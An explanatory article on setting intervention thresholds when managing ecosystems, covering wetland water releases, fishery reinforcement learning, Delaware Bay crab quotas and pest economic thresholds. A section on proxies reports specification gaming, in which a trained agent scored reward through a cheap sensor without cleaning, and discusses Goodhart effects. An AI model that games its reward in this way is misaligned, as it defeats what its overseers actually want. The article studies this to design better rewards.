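# Intervention thresholds for AI systems that manage ecosystems

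## Ecosystem management, AI agents and the three kinds of threshold

Ecosystem management means steering a fishery, forest, river or wetland towards outcomes that people want, such as a steady catch or the survival of a rare bird. Managers set quotas, open sluices, cull pests and close land to grazing. They need a point at which to start each measure and a point at which to stop it, and these points are called intervention thresholds. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the supporting work, mostly identifying animals and tracking their numbers, and researchers have begun to train programs that would also choose the action. Such a program needs intervention thresholds just as a human manager does, and someone has to be able to check them.

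### One decision about water

*Structured decision making as a conceptual framework to identify thresholds for conservation* (Martin, Runge and colleagues, 2009) uses a hypothetical wetland to show how a management decision breaks down into parts. The wetland can hold 2,000 units of water, and the manager must decide how much to release this year. Nearby farms want some of it for irrigation, but a species of special interest lives there in scattered patches of habitat and disappears from more of them when the water is low. AI researchers break such decisions into much the same parts, under slightly different names.

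The state is what the manager observes before deciding, here the water level and the share of habitat patches that the species occupies. The action is the release, from zero to 2,000 units in steps of 100. The reward is a number that measures how good the result is. In this example it equals the water delivered to the farms, or zero if the release would leave the species in fewer than 30 per cent of its patches the following year. The manager wants the largest total reward over many years, and a release that empties the wetland now reduces the rewards in later years. A model is a set of equations that turn this year's state and action into next year's state, with rainfall as a random input. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible state. With 1,500 units in the wetland and half the patches occupied, for example, the best policy in this model gives a release of 600. The agent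 is whoever or whatever observes the state and applies the policy, whether a warden, a committee or a program.

### Thresholds in nature, in values and in action

At least three numbers in this example could be called thresholds, and Martin and colleagues complain that ecologists often conflate them.

An ecological threshold is a value of a state variable at which a small change greatly alters how the ecosystem behaves. In the wetland model, the threshold is 1,500 units of water, below which the species colonises no empty patches. A real example occurs in the Chihuahuan Desert, where a modest shift in rainfall can turn grassland into shrubland.

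A utility threshold is a point at which a small change greatly alters how much people value the outcome. The 30 per cent requirement is one example. The people with a stake in the wetland chose it, perhaps because they want the species at its historical level, and fieldwork could not prove that choice wrong. A national park might set its threshold at the population that gives visitors a one-in-ten chance of seeing the animal.

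A decision threshold, also called an intervention threshold, is the value of the state at which the best action changes, for instance from releasing nothing to releasing something. It is calculated from the model, the objective and the available actions rather than picked directly. The water level at which releases should begin usually rises if stakeholders raise their requirement from 30 to 50 per cent of patches, and usually falls if biologists discover that the species can colonise patches in a much drier wetland than they had thought.

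Using the utility threshold as the decision threshold is a damaging mistake, and conservation programmes routinely make it with declining species. A population shrinks when its growth rate (next year's numbers divided by this year's) falls below 1, which nobody wants, so managers monitor the population and step in once a statistical test detects a significant decline. To keep the growth rate above 1, they would usually have had to act earlier, while the population was still holding steady.

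The wetland has the same delay. This year's water level determines which patches the species loses or gains by next year, so occupancy lags behind the water. A manager who releases water freely until occupancy falls to 30 per cent may find that the wetland is already too dry, and can then only stop all releases and wait for rain. Martin and colleagues simulated a similar rule, which released 550 units (the average annual rainfall) whenever occupancy was above 30 per cent and nothing when it was below. The farms received an average of 409 units a year, against 504 under the calculated policy, and the species dropped below its required level more often. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the simple rule also ignores the water level and has only two settings, and Martin and colleagues present it as one scenario among many. But average occupancy under the calculated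 policy was 46 per cent, well above the required level.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

Crossing an ecological threshold is sometimes harmless in the long run. In the wetland model, for example, colonisation resumes as soon as the water rises back above 1,500 units. A tipping point is an ecological threshold beyond which the system moves to a different stable state and tends to stay there. The system then recovers only if the condition that caused the shift goes back well past the level at which the collapse happened. Ecologists call the gap between the collapse and recovery levels hysteresis.

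A shallow lake is the textbook case. Phosphorus washes in from farmland and feeds algae, which turn clear water murky. Some of it leaves through the outflow or settles into the mud. Once the water is rich enough in phosphorus, though, the mud starts giving back what it has stored. A simple model puts these flows into one equation for the phosphorus *P* in the water:

*dP/dt = a − bP + P²/(1 + P²)*

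Here *a* is the inflow from the land, *bP* is the loss, and the last term is the recycling from the mud, which rises steeply over the middle range of *P*. All quantities are in rescaled units. If *b* is 0.52 and the inflow rises slowly from zero, the lake stays clear until *a* passes about 0.074. The clear state then disappears, and phosphorus climbs from about 0.31 to about 1.44. Cutting the inflow back to 0.07 now has almost no effect, because phosphorus from the mud keeps the water murky. The lake clears only when the inflow falls below about 0.020, a little over a quarter of the level that tipped it. Between those two values, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history.

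If *b* is below 0.5 in this model, a murky lake stays murky however much the inflow is cut. Martin and colleagues call a condition that the system cannot leave, such as global extinction, an absorbing state, and they point out that the best decision may be very different when crossing a threshold leads to one. A local extinction that neighbouring populations can reverse may justify some risk in return for a larger harvest. Where recovery is slow or impossible, acting late causes far greater losses than acting early, and the decision threshold moves further from the tipping point. Ecologists usually define resilience as the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it changes state. The lake's resilience shrinks as the inflow approaches 0.074, even though the water may still look clear.

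### Two names for a loop of acting and observing

Managers rarely know their ecosystem as well as the equations above require. In adaptive management, a term from the 1970s, they therefore act on their best current understanding, monitor the results, revise that understanding and decide again. *Thresholds for conservation and management* (Nichols, Eaton and Martin, 2014) treats this as structured decision-making for decisions that recur and have uncertain outcomes. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting this way since 1995. It keeps several competing models of how hunting affects duck numbers, gives more weight to those whose predictions come closer to the survey results, and sets quotas accordingly. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also describes a less tidy case. For nearly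 a decade, the United States Geological Survey worked on the flows below a hydropower dam on the Tallapoosa River, where anglers, boaters, fish and power generation competed for the water. To make the problem solvable, the analysts had to reduce it to three river states and four flow options, and the best flow regime is still disputed. Many managers use no formal models and adjust by experience.

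Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of AI in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and shifts its policy towards the actions that bring the most reward over the long run. Training usually happens in a simulator because an untrained agent makes many bad decisions. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) uses a fishery as its example. The state is the number of fish, the action is this year's quota and the reward is the catch the fleet lands. Once the agent has been trained on simulated fish, a manager could enter the observed stock and read off a quota. In model-free RL, the agent learns which quotas have brought high rewards in which states, without having to predict next year's stock.

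The duck managers and the fishery agent both observe the state, act, observe what followed, revise, and act again. Duck managers revise their confidence in rival models and then work out a new policy from them, while a model-free agent revises the policy itself. The difference in speed probably matters more. The managers learn from real ducks, and hunting seasons come only once a year. An agent can run through hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes before anyone uses it, but it also learns whatever errors the simulator contains. Its developers normally freeze the policy after this training.

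### How much the machine decides

"AI that manages an ecosystem" can describe very different arrangements, and it helps to separate them by who makes the choice.

An advisory program makes recommendations and a person decides. One example is CAPTAIN, which learns which sites to protect and in what order. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, who built a new version of CAPTAIN, write in *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) that such tools should inform human decision-makers, not carry out protection decisions themselves. Turning a recommended map into protected areas takes legal and political steps that their model leaves out. Advice can still have a large influence because, as Chapman and colleagues argued in 2022, whoever defines the states, actions and reward shapes the policy even when elected officials keep the final say.

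With automatic action inside fixed bounds, people set the trigger and the permitted response in advance, and a machine carries out the response when the trigger is met. In *AI-powered Fish Trap to Protect Norwegian Rivers*, the Norwegian research institute Simula describes a prototype that it and its partners installed in the Storelva river in 2022, with a gate that lets native salmon and trout through and diverts invasive pink salmon. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026) describes a device on the Tibetan Plateau that recognises bears in thermal images and sets off a deterrent within milliseconds. Even COTSbot, an underwater robot that navigates the Great Barrier Reef by itself and gives crown-of-thorns starfish lethal injections, fits this description better than the word "autonomous", because people chose the species and the treatment.

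Autonomous choice begins when the system decides when and how strongly to act in situations that nobody has reviewed individually in advance. An example would be a fishery agent whose quotas took effect without human approval. The decision threshold is then implicit in a trained policy, so people can find it only by testing what the agent does in many different states.

### What AI does in ecosystems today

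Most of the AI used in ecosystems in 2026 does monitoring. *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers the main uses: finding animals in camera-trap pictures, picking out species in sound recordings, inferring behaviour from tags, mapping habitat from satellites, searching online adverts for illegal wildlife trade, and summarising research. These systems produce detections, trends, alerts or lists of priorities, which people then have to interpret and act on. In the British Bat Survey, the paper's worked example, volunteers put out recorders, the BatDetect2 model identifies the calls, and experts check the uncertain ones. The resulting population trends feed into national conservation reporting.

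Monitoring with AI is growing in scale. *Inside the $100M AI bet to track wildlife across the Amazon* (Cornwall, 2026) reports on Amazon.ia, an initiative to follow the forest's animals in real time. Monitoring can also lead directly to human action. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) cites Indigenous groups in the Brazilian Amazon who have used drone data and AI tools to defend their territory against illegal miners.

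The biggest change is a shorter delay between an event and a response. Many newer devices run the model next to the sensor and send out only the result, so a ranger can get an alert while the animal is still there. Vuilliomenet and colleagues found 82 studies of such field computing, with three published in 2017 and 19 in 2025. Few tracked a device's accuracy throughout its deployment. Some devices also discard whatever they classify as noise, so an expert can't check it later. That is a weakness if a policy is going to act on the output. allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026), an analysis by conservation researchers, gives the example of a model trained on city recordings that wrongly detects pigeons everywhere. An agent relying on that model would start from the wrong state, so even a perfect policy would give the wrong action.

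Predicting how a whole ecosystem will respond to an intervention is further off. In November 2026, the University of Oxford's *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI in ecology* announced a research agenda for large models that would learn from genetic, satellite, sound and field data together. No such model has been finished yet.

As for trained agents that choose the action, Chapman and colleagues described RL-driven environmental decision-making in 2022 as "primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea", and that still looks about right four years later. The fish gate and the bear deterrent are new uses of AI in the field, and FISHBIO's *aquasort project* page describes another sorting door, which the company tested in northern Norway during the 2025 pink salmon run. But the AI in these machines recognises animals, and the response to each animal is a fixed rule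 that people wrote. RL research has advanced in simulators. In the version of CAPTAIN that Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested on New Zealand marine data, 60 of 583 species end up critically endangered without protection, compared with five or six under the policies that chose sites in small batches. Those figures come from one training run per method, with synthetic disturbances and time steps that aren't tied to calendar time.

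Two broader reviews support the same conclusion. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes RL for irrigation and harvest decisions on farms as an area researchers are now exploring, and lists environmental management among the comparable opportunities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few field uses outside games, language models and robotics. Its cases include pricing, dispatch, inventory and building control, but none involves an ecosystem. The survey adds that few field applications are adequately documented, so it could easily have missed an unpublicized trial in a fishery or reserve.

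## Choosing what the system should protect

To calculate a decision threshold, someone must first express what people want as a number. This took one line for the hypothetical wetland, but real objectives take longer. One of the best-documented cases is Delaware Bay, on the Atlantic coast of the United States. Red knots, a threatened shorebird, stop there each spring to eat horseshoe crab eggs on their way to the Arctic, and fishers catch the same crabs for bait. Since 2013, the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC) has used an optimisation model to help set the crab catch. The model maximises a reward over time, although it is not a trained RL agent, and the choices behind that reward are on record.

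### From an aim to a reward

*A Framework for Adaptive Management of Horseshoe Crab Harvest* (McGowan, Smith and colleagues, 2009) starts with the aim of allowing as much harvest as possible while keeping the ecosystem intact and leaving enough habitat for migrating shorebirds. Most people could accept that aim, but an optimiser cannot maximise it until it is made measurable. The first measurable version required 90 per cent of early-arriving red knots to reach 180 grams by 28 May. The working group dropped it because "early-arriving" was hard to define, the share of birds reaching that weight was very hard to measure, and weight mattered only as a means to a larger population.

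The replacement gave a harvested female crab a value of 1 if there were at least 45,000 red knots or at least 11.2 million female crabs, and 0 otherwise. The group had first chosen 30,000 birds, an achievable number that would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. After meeting the Commission's technical committees, it raised the number to 45,000 to bring it closer to historical numbers. The 45,000 figure is still a utility threshold, although biology informed the choice.

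A revision in 2021 replaced this switch with a sum, which Compass Resource Management's *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework Stakeholder Engagement Final Report* (2026) sets out:

*reward = H + B + H × B*

Here *H* is the utility of the year's crab harvest and *B* is the utility of red knot abundance. If each runs from 0 to 1, the total score is 1 when one of them is 1 and the other is 0, and 3 when both are 1. The product of *H* and *B* favours doing well on both, but a larger harvest can still compensate for fewer birds.

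The shape of *B* mattered as much as the formula. *B* stayed near zero until the population approached 81,900 birds, and the bay has had 40,000 to 50,000 for the past decade. A fall to 20,000 would have reduced that year's reward by almost nothing, although it would have made the rewarded level harder to reach. At a workshop in January 2026, conservation groups rated how satisfied they would be with different numbers of birds in 2050. The curve drawn from their answers penalises a fall from today's numbers and rises more gradually above them. Fishers and dealers valued one female crab at 2.65 males, up from 2 in the existing model, because females are larger and bait more traps.

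Some participants also wanted the reward to include habitat, other shorebirds or the female crabs left in the water. Commission and technical staff replied that any new term had to be measurable, predictable with a model and within the framework's scope. These conditions are sensible, but they mean the reward can include a species only after someone has surveyed and modelled it.

### Time and limits

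An agent that maximises reward over many years also needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each year of delay. At 5 per cent a year, a tonne of fish caught 50 years from now counts for about 9 per cent of a tonne caught today. At 1 per cent, it counts for about 61 per cent.

The rate moves the threshold directly. Suppose a stock of size *N* grows by *rN(1 − N/K)* a year, where *K* is the largest stock the sea can support, and suppose that fishing costs nothing and the price of fish is constant. Leaving one more fish in the water pays only while the extra growth it brings, *r(1 − 2N/K)*, exceeds the discount rate *δ*. The best rule is then to catch everything above

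*N\* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)*

If *r* is 20 per cent, this threshold is half of *K* without discounting, 37.5 per cent of *K* at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and 25 per cent of *K* at a rate of 10 per cent. At a discount rate of 20 per cent or more, the best policy under this reward is to catch every fish at once. The designer cannot derive the discount rate from the biology of the fish.

Designers must also decide whether a limit is a penalty or a hard constraint. A penalty subtracts from the reward for every bird or crab below the limit, so a large enough catch can outweigh a breach. A hard constraint rules out any action that would breach the limit, however large the gain. Managers can constrain their own catch in this way, but not the number of red knots, which also depends on conditions in the Arctic. They can at most cap the probability that the number of birds falls below the limit.

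The 2021 harvest rules in Delaware Bay would have allowed some catch however few crabs remained, because the modellers had fitted them to data that included no such low populations. In 2026 the technical committees proposed a hard limit that would ban the harvest of females if their estimated number fell below 7 million, the median of the figures committee members suggested. At least two stakeholders accepted this only as a stopgap, because the number of females could fall by 63 per cent, from about 19 million now, before the limit applied.

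### One fish stock, three rules

Changing the objective can change the shape of a rule. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) optimised harvest control rules for a simulated stock of walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in Alberta. For total catch, one of the best rules stops fishing below about 0.4 kilograms of fish per hectare and takes 63 per cent a year above 2.1. For steady catch, the reward is each year's catch raised to the power 0.6, so doubling the catch makes it worth only about 1.5 times as much. The best rules for this objective take a nearly constant 12 or 13 per cent. When only fish older than ten years count, the best policy is to let a large generation grow up and then fish in short bursts at rates of around 75 per cent. The objective does not always single out one threshold, since several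 very different rules did almost equally well for total catch.

### When the reward is a stand-in

The trophy policy also shows how a reward can go wrong. The reward was based only on the weight of old fish, and the trained policy closed the fishery for years at a time, although anglers who want big fish presumably also want to fish most summers. The weight of old fish was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about.

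A proxy can track the real aim well until something optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper, found that across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising a proxy first improves the true result and, past some point, makes it worse. The abandoned red knot target could have failed this way. It was based on the percentage of birds that reached 180 grams, so a population of eleven would have met it if ten were heavy enough. With fewer birds competing for the eggs, each survivor would probably find it easier to reach that weight. An optimiser set to maximise harvest while meeting the target would therefore have had little incentive to stop the population shrinking. This failure is hypothetical, because nobody ran such an optimiser.

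*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) separates several sources of error, and Delaware Bay may have an example of each. A reward can include the right things in the wrong proportions, as one stakeholder believes the equal weights on crabs and birds do. It can measure the right concept by the wrong quantity, as with the birds' body weight. It can also cover too small an area. Some workshop participants argued that closing the bay to female harvest may only move the catch to other regions, where the bay's reward does not count it. In some of the paper's simulations, behaviour changed abruptly as the trained model became more capable, so a proxy that worked with a weak optimiser may fail with a stronger one.

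Adding a constraint can help prevent a system from gaming its reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent rewarded through a cheap sensor found two ways to score well without cleaning. A constraint penalising those two tricks removed them from the final policy and recovered much of the real performance. But the designers already knew which tricks to penalise, and the environment was a tiny grid. In a fishery, managers might discover a trick only after the stock had fallen.

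### Who writes the reward

In a 2022 paper, Chapman and colleagues adapted three forms of power from the political theorist Steven Lukes to analyse the influence of whoever defines the states, actions and rewards in RL. Decision-making power means getting other people to comply. A designer exercises it by writing a reward that puts one group's interests first and then implementing the result. Agenda-setting power is control over the context of the decision, such as which kinds of reward and simulated environment anyone considers. World-making power shapes what people accept as reality, through the lists of states and actions and the equations that connect them. For instance, an agent that can only set annual fishing quotas cannot recommend closing part of the sea for a month, and its users may stop considering it.

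The paper concedes that human-made models raise the same problem and that RL mainly shifts the power to new people, especially software developers and technology companies. The Delaware Bay case supports this. Public agencies and their scientists led the work there without using a neural network. Yet only bait fishers and dealers supplied the relative value of a female crab, the conditions for adding terms to the reward excluded habitat, and a catch of zero was not among the possible answers.

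Critics also say that the model misrepresents the bay. The campaign group Defenders of Wildlife says in *Fisheries commission urged to maintain prohibition on female crab harvest* that the model predicts red knots would increase even if every horseshoe crab vanished. If so, the birds' needs would do little to limit the harvest the optimiser recommends. ASMFC (2022) reports that in the model, more crabs improved the survival of adult red knots but not the recruitment of new birds. Both statements can be true if the effect on survival is small. The independent reviewers found the revision suitable for management advice.

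Chapman and colleagues argue that RL also makes the solution harder for people to question. The Delaware Bay rules were equations, and members of the public noticed that they never reached zero. With a neural network, they have no such formula to read. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues could still graph their trained walleye policy because it had only two inputs. The problem grows with the number of inputs, so it is likely to be worst in the complicated ecosystems where RL has most to offer.

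An agent with direct control of the quota would have opened the bay to female harvest, but people have the final say. Since 2022 the model's output has included some female harvest, but the Commission's board has set the female quota at zero every year, citing widespread public concern. For 2025 the board rejected a recommended harvest of 175,000 females.

A designer could try to avoid the argument by using inverse RL to infer the reward from managers' past decisions, a method Chapman and colleagues included in their 2023 comparison of RL with adaptive management. But the same decisions can have different motives. The board's zeros could reflect a very high value on red knots, distrust of the model or a wish to avoid a public dispute, and each explanation implies a different threshold for next year.

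### Setting a threshold in a workshop

Chapman and colleagues propose open code, documented training, clear responsibility and the participation of the people affected. Addison, de Bie and Rumpff tried participation in *Setting conservation management thresholds using a novel participatory modeling approach* (2015). They studied a rocky shore in a marine national park in Victoria, Australia, where visitors trample a mat-forming seaweed that shelters many other species. Eleven managers, rangers and ecologists met for a day to consider four levels of seaweed cover (70, 42, 30 and 15 per cent) and four management options, from doing nothing to building a steel boardwalk. For each combination, they estimated the seaweed cover, cost, visitor satisfaction and visitor numbers after three years, giving optimistic, pessimistic and best-guess figures.

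Each option's score was a weighted sum, *V = Σ wⱼxⱼ*, where *xⱼ* is the result on objective *j*, scaled from 0 to 1, and *wⱼ* is its weight. Two managers set the weights at 0.35 for seaweed, 0.30 for visitor satisfaction, and 0.18 each for cost and visitor numbers. On the pessimistic figures, current management scored highest at 70 per cent cover. A package of more ranger visits and partial closures on hot days scored highest at 42 and 30 per cent. At 15 per cent, current management scored highest again because the extra money would achieve too little. This put the threshold for the stronger package between 15 and 42 per cent, and a cautious manager would choose 42.

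At 42 per cent seaweed cover, the published estimates give the stronger package a score of 0.350, only slightly above current management's 0.342. The package scores higher only if seaweed has at least about 1.6 times the weight of cost, and the two managers' ratio was about 1.9. Managers who gave cost slightly more weight would have found no level of cover at which to act, even with the same ecological estimates. Seaweed cover is also a proxy for the diversity of life on the reef. But the workshop made all of this visible, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them in a spreadsheet.

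Participants can set limits for people as well as for nature. Chaigneau, Coulthard and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating basic needs to reconcile poverty and ecosystem services*, asked focus groups in eight communities in Kenya and Mozambique at what point a household suffers serious harm, such as going a whole day without food. They then surveyed 1,130 households against those thresholds. An agent managing a nearby reef could treat such a threshold as a hard constraint, alongside the limit on fish, so that it could not let a family go hungry to gain more coral.

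### What people disagree about

Better workshops would not settle every dispute, because some people object to what the reward counts as a benefit in the first place.

Those who put harvest first point to livelihoods. The Delaware Bay fishers note that the maximum catch of 210,000 females is a small fraction of the population (about 1 per cent of the current estimate), and that they already have to throw females back at sea. People who put the survival of species first would rather risk a lost season, which fishers can recover from, than a permanent extinction. They want caution while habitat shrinks and the climate changes, and some would accept female harvest only once the red knot has met its legal recovery criteria.

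People concerned with individual animals reject both camps' focus on populations. The philosopher Tom Regan argued in 1983 that individual animals have rights, which the good of the ecosystem cannot override. On this view, a thriving population does not justify killing its members for bait. The bay's model counts the 15 per cent of bled crabs assumed to die after biomedical companies take their blood. If crabs can suffer, a welfare-based reward would also have to count what happens to the other 85 per cent.

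Defenders of wildness object to the control itself. In 1982, the philosopher Robert Elliot compared a restored landscape to a forged painting. It may look identical to the original, but the original's value lay partly in its origin. By that reasoning, an agent that held every species at its target number through constant small corrections would destroy some of the ecosystem's value even if it always met its targets. Designers can't address this objection by choosing a different target for the state of the ecosystem, although they could penalize each intervention. Managers can reply that a reef walked on by thousands of visitors is hardly free of human influence, and that leaving it alone is also a choice.

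### How rangers set terms for AI

Indigenous land managers have also asked who owns the knowledge that goes into such a system. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, told Mongabay (2026) that Indigenous knowledge is not data for others to harvest. A commentary in the same outlet, *AI-centered conservation efforts can only be ethical if Indigenous people help lead* (2026), calls for Indigenous partners to help design the tools and for communities to control their own data. It cites a sea-ice forecasting service led by Alaska Natives.

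The Warddeken rangers of West Arnhem, in northern Australia, have put terms like these into practice, though for monitoring rather than automated action. Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026) describes how, after long consultation over safeguards, they and their research partners ran camera-trap pictures through MegaDetector, a program that detects animals in images. This cut the number of pictures needing human review from 925,088 to 172,290, and the processing time from six months to two. The rangers wanted to keep local jobs and knowledge as well as save time, so they did not automate the rest. People still verify the results, and the rangers have used some of the time saved to identify species and document their language. The landowners still make decisions about the land. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, said it was important to talk to elders about using the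 technology the right way on Country, the Aboriginal Australian term for ancestral land.

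## Calculating the point at which to act

Once people have decided what a system should protect, they can calculate the intervention threshold. The simplest calculation comes from farming, where the objective is money and the decision is whether to spray this week. The calculation is harder for wetlands and fisheries, because an action taken now changes the choices available next year. None of these methods depends on AI, but a trained agent has to solve the same problems, and people can check its answer against the exact one where one exists.

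### When a treatment pays for itself

In 1959, a group of Californian entomologists, worried about the overuse of new insecticides, proposed that farmers should tolerate pests until the damage justified the cost of treatment. They called the lowest density at which this happens the economic injury level. Their paper gave no formula for it, and the first calculated levels appeared more than a decade later. Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley (1986), in *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice*, blame the missing mathematics for some of the delay. They write the level as

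*injury level = C / (V × I × D × K)*

Here *C* is the cost of the treatment per hectare and *V* is the price of a tonne of the crop. *I* is the injury one pest does, such as the share of leaf area it eats, and *D* is the yield lost for each unit of injury. *K* is the proportion of that loss the treatment prevents. Researchers can measure *I* and *D* together by plotting yield loss against the number of pests and taking the slope of the line, as *Stochastic modeling of economic injury levels with respect to yearly trends* explains.

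Suppose a treatment costs 40 dollars per hectare and the crop sells for 200 dollars a tonne. Each extra pest per plant reduces the yield by 0.02 tonnes per hectare (this is *I × D*), and the treatment prevents 80 per cent of the loss. The injury level is then 40 / (200 × 0.02 × 0.8), or 12.5 pests per plant. At that density, the pests would destroy 0.25 tonnes per hectare, worth 50 dollars, and the treatment would save 40 dollars of that, equal to its cost.

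A higher crop price lowers the injury level, while a more expensive or less effective treatment raises it. For example, if spraying prevents only 40 per cent of the loss, the farmer should wait until there are 25 pests per plant, because spraying at 12.5 would cost 40 dollars and save only 20 dollars' worth of crop.

The farmer has to act before the pests reach the injury level, which is the break-even point, because they keep multiplying until the treatment works. If they increase by 10 per cent a day and treatment takes three days to arrange and work, the farmer must start at 12.5 / 1.1³, or about 9.4 pests per plant. Entomologists call this earlier trigger for action the economic threshold.

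The trigger also depends on the interval between counts. With weekly inspections, the pests could pass 9.4 the day after an inspection and go unnoticed for six days. A safe trigger would have to allow for ten days of growth, and would be about 4.8. Daily counts, perhaps from a camera and a recognition model, would allow a trigger of about 8.5. The farmer would then avoid spraying the populations that die back by themselves between those two densities.

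### Soybean aphids

Ragsdale, McCornack and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Threshold for Soybean Aphid*, measured these quantities in 19 field experiments across six American states. They let aphids build up to different levels before spraying and compared the harvests. The injury level averaged 674 aphids per plant over 36 combinations of treatment cost, soybean price and expected yield. Untreated populations grew by an average of 13.8 per cent a day, so a farmer who needs a week to arrange spraying should act at 674 / 1.138⁷, or about 273 aphids per plant, while one who needs only three days can wait until about 458.

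The threshold depends heavily on the growth rate. The slowest population in the trials grew by 5.3 per cent a day and the fastest by 29.8 per cent. Using those rates instead of the average would put the seven-day threshold at about 470 and 109 aphids respectively. Other researchers had earlier used growth rates from the laboratory, where aphids can double in a day and a half, and calculated a threshold of three aphids per plant. Ragsdale and colleagues reject that figure as unrealistic, because predators, weather and the condition of the plants slow the aphids' growth outdoors. Yet three aphids gave the highest economic return in the earlier model, so an agent trained in it would presumably have learned to spray almost every infested field.

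Acting too early causes harms that the formula omits. Spraying kills the insects that eat aphids, and exposing more aphids to insecticide gives resistant ones more chance to spread. Pedigo and colleagues add chemical residues, effects on neighbouring fields and harm to human health. A designer could include these harms in *C*, but would first have to put a price on them.

Experts also disagree about whether the threshold should change with prices. For a seven-day delay, Ragsdale and colleagues calculated thresholds ranging from 111 aphids, when soybeans are valuable and spraying is cheap, to 567, when soybeans are less valuable and spraying is expensive. Iowa State University Extension's *The economics of soybean aphid* nevertheless recommends a fixed threshold of 250. The formula assumes that every aphid reduces the yield, but soybean plants can tolerate light feeding. According to the Iowa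 advisers, 250 aphids is well below the damage boundary, the density at which yield starts to fall, and small populations often never reach the injury level. When soybean prices rise, the formula can therefore produce a threshold so low that spraying would save no yield. SDSU Extension, the advisory service of South Dakota State University, also uses 250, partly because it is easier to remember than 273. A program that recalculated the threshold from daily prices would need a rule to keep the injury level from falling below the damage boundary.

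Other studies apply the same arithmetic to different measurements. *Estimation of the Economic Threshold for the Fall Army Worm Spodoptera frugiperda*, a study of maize in northern Mexico, uses leaf damage instead of a count of caterpillars. Two sprays cost 127 dollars per hectare and maize sold for 325 dollars a tonne, so treatment paid for itself if it saved about 390 kilograms per hectare, a loss that corresponded to 12.05 per cent leaf damage. The study advises acting below that level. In *Damage patterns and growth stage-specific economic thresholds*, spraying sesame costs 50 dollars per hectare and the crop is worth 2,550, so spraying pays for itself once caterpillars would take about 2 per cent of the crop. That calculation assumes the spray kills every caterpillar. If it killed 80 per cent, the break-even level would be a quarter higher.

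Farms that follow thresholds spray less insecticide. Bueno, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Advancements, Challenges, and Future Perspectives of Soybean-Integrated Pest Management*, report on eleven seasons in the Brazilian state of Paraná. Public advisers counted pests at least weekly on participating farms and recommended insecticide only when a threshold was reached. These farms averaged 1.7 insecticide sprays a season, against 3.6 on other farms, and their yields were 2.8 per cent higher. The farms were not randomly assigned, and the programme also promoted other measures, so thresholds may account for only part of the difference. In the 2023/24 season, only 31.4 per cent of the state's soybean farmers used the approach, although 78.8 per cent said they knew how. Many fear losing yield if they wait, and farms are short of the labour needed to count insects. Automated counting could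 reduce the labour needed, but would probably do less to reassure farmers about yield.

### Working backwards through the wetland

The pest formula treats each season separately, so it doesn't suit the wetland that Martin and colleagues describe, where water released this year may be needed next year. Stochastic dynamic programming accounts for these later effects by working backwards from the future through a known model that includes random events.

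The model first has to predict next year's state. Next year's water equals this year's water plus rainfall minus the release, up to the wetland's capacity. Rainfall averages 550 units with a standard deviation of 104, so about two years in three bring between 446 and 654. The species' occupancy changes according to

*next year's occupancy = ψ(1 − e) + (1 − ψ)c*

where *ψ* is the share of patches occupied now, *e* is the chance that the species disappears from an occupied patch and *c* is the chance that it colonises an empty one. Disappearances become more likely as the water falls. As before, colonisation needs 1,500 units of water, and a release earns nothing if it would take expected occupancy below 0.3.

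The method then gives every state *x* a value *V(x)*, the largest total reward that the manager can expect from that state onwards:

*V(x) = max over d of [ U(x, d) + Σ P(x′ | x, d) V′(x′) ]*

*U(x, d)* is this year's reward for choosing release *d*. The sum covers every state *x′* that might follow and weights its value next year, *V′(x′)*, by its probability *P*. The best release gives the largest total in the brackets.

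Each year's values depend on the next year's, so the computer starts from an imaginary final year and works backwards. Nothing after that year counts, so the best choice in it is the largest release that still earns a reward. This gives a value for every possible state in the final year. The computer uses those values to find the best release and the value for every state one year earlier, then repeats the step for each earlier year. Martin and colleagues continued until the best releases had stayed the same for 100 steps in a row. By then the imaginary final year no longer affected which releases were best.

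In the earlier example, with 1,500 units of water and half the patches occupied, the best release is 600, which leaves 1,450 units for next year after average rainfall. Releasing 700 would give the farms another 100 units now but leave only 1,350. It would be the better choice only if the drier wetland reduced the expected future reward by less than 100. The decision threshold between releasing 600 and 700 lies where the immediate gain equals the future loss. This is the same break-even reasoning as in the pest formula, except that it also counts the lost value of next year's wetland.

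Working backwards also takes far less calculation than comparing every possible sequence of releases. With 21 possible releases a year, there are about 5 × 10³⁹ sequences over 30 years, but the method solves each state only once for each year. However, the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. If each variable has 20 possible levels, two variables give 400 states and six give 64 million. Researchers who want to include more species or age groups therefore often use approximate methods, including RL.

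The result is a table that gives the best release for each combination of water level and occupancy. Releases increase with both, but none exceeds 800 units, although the manager could release up to 2,000. Unless the wetland is quite full, releases begin only when occupancy is already above the 30 per cent limit. When the wetland is nearly full, holding water back achieves little because the next rain would probably make it overflow.

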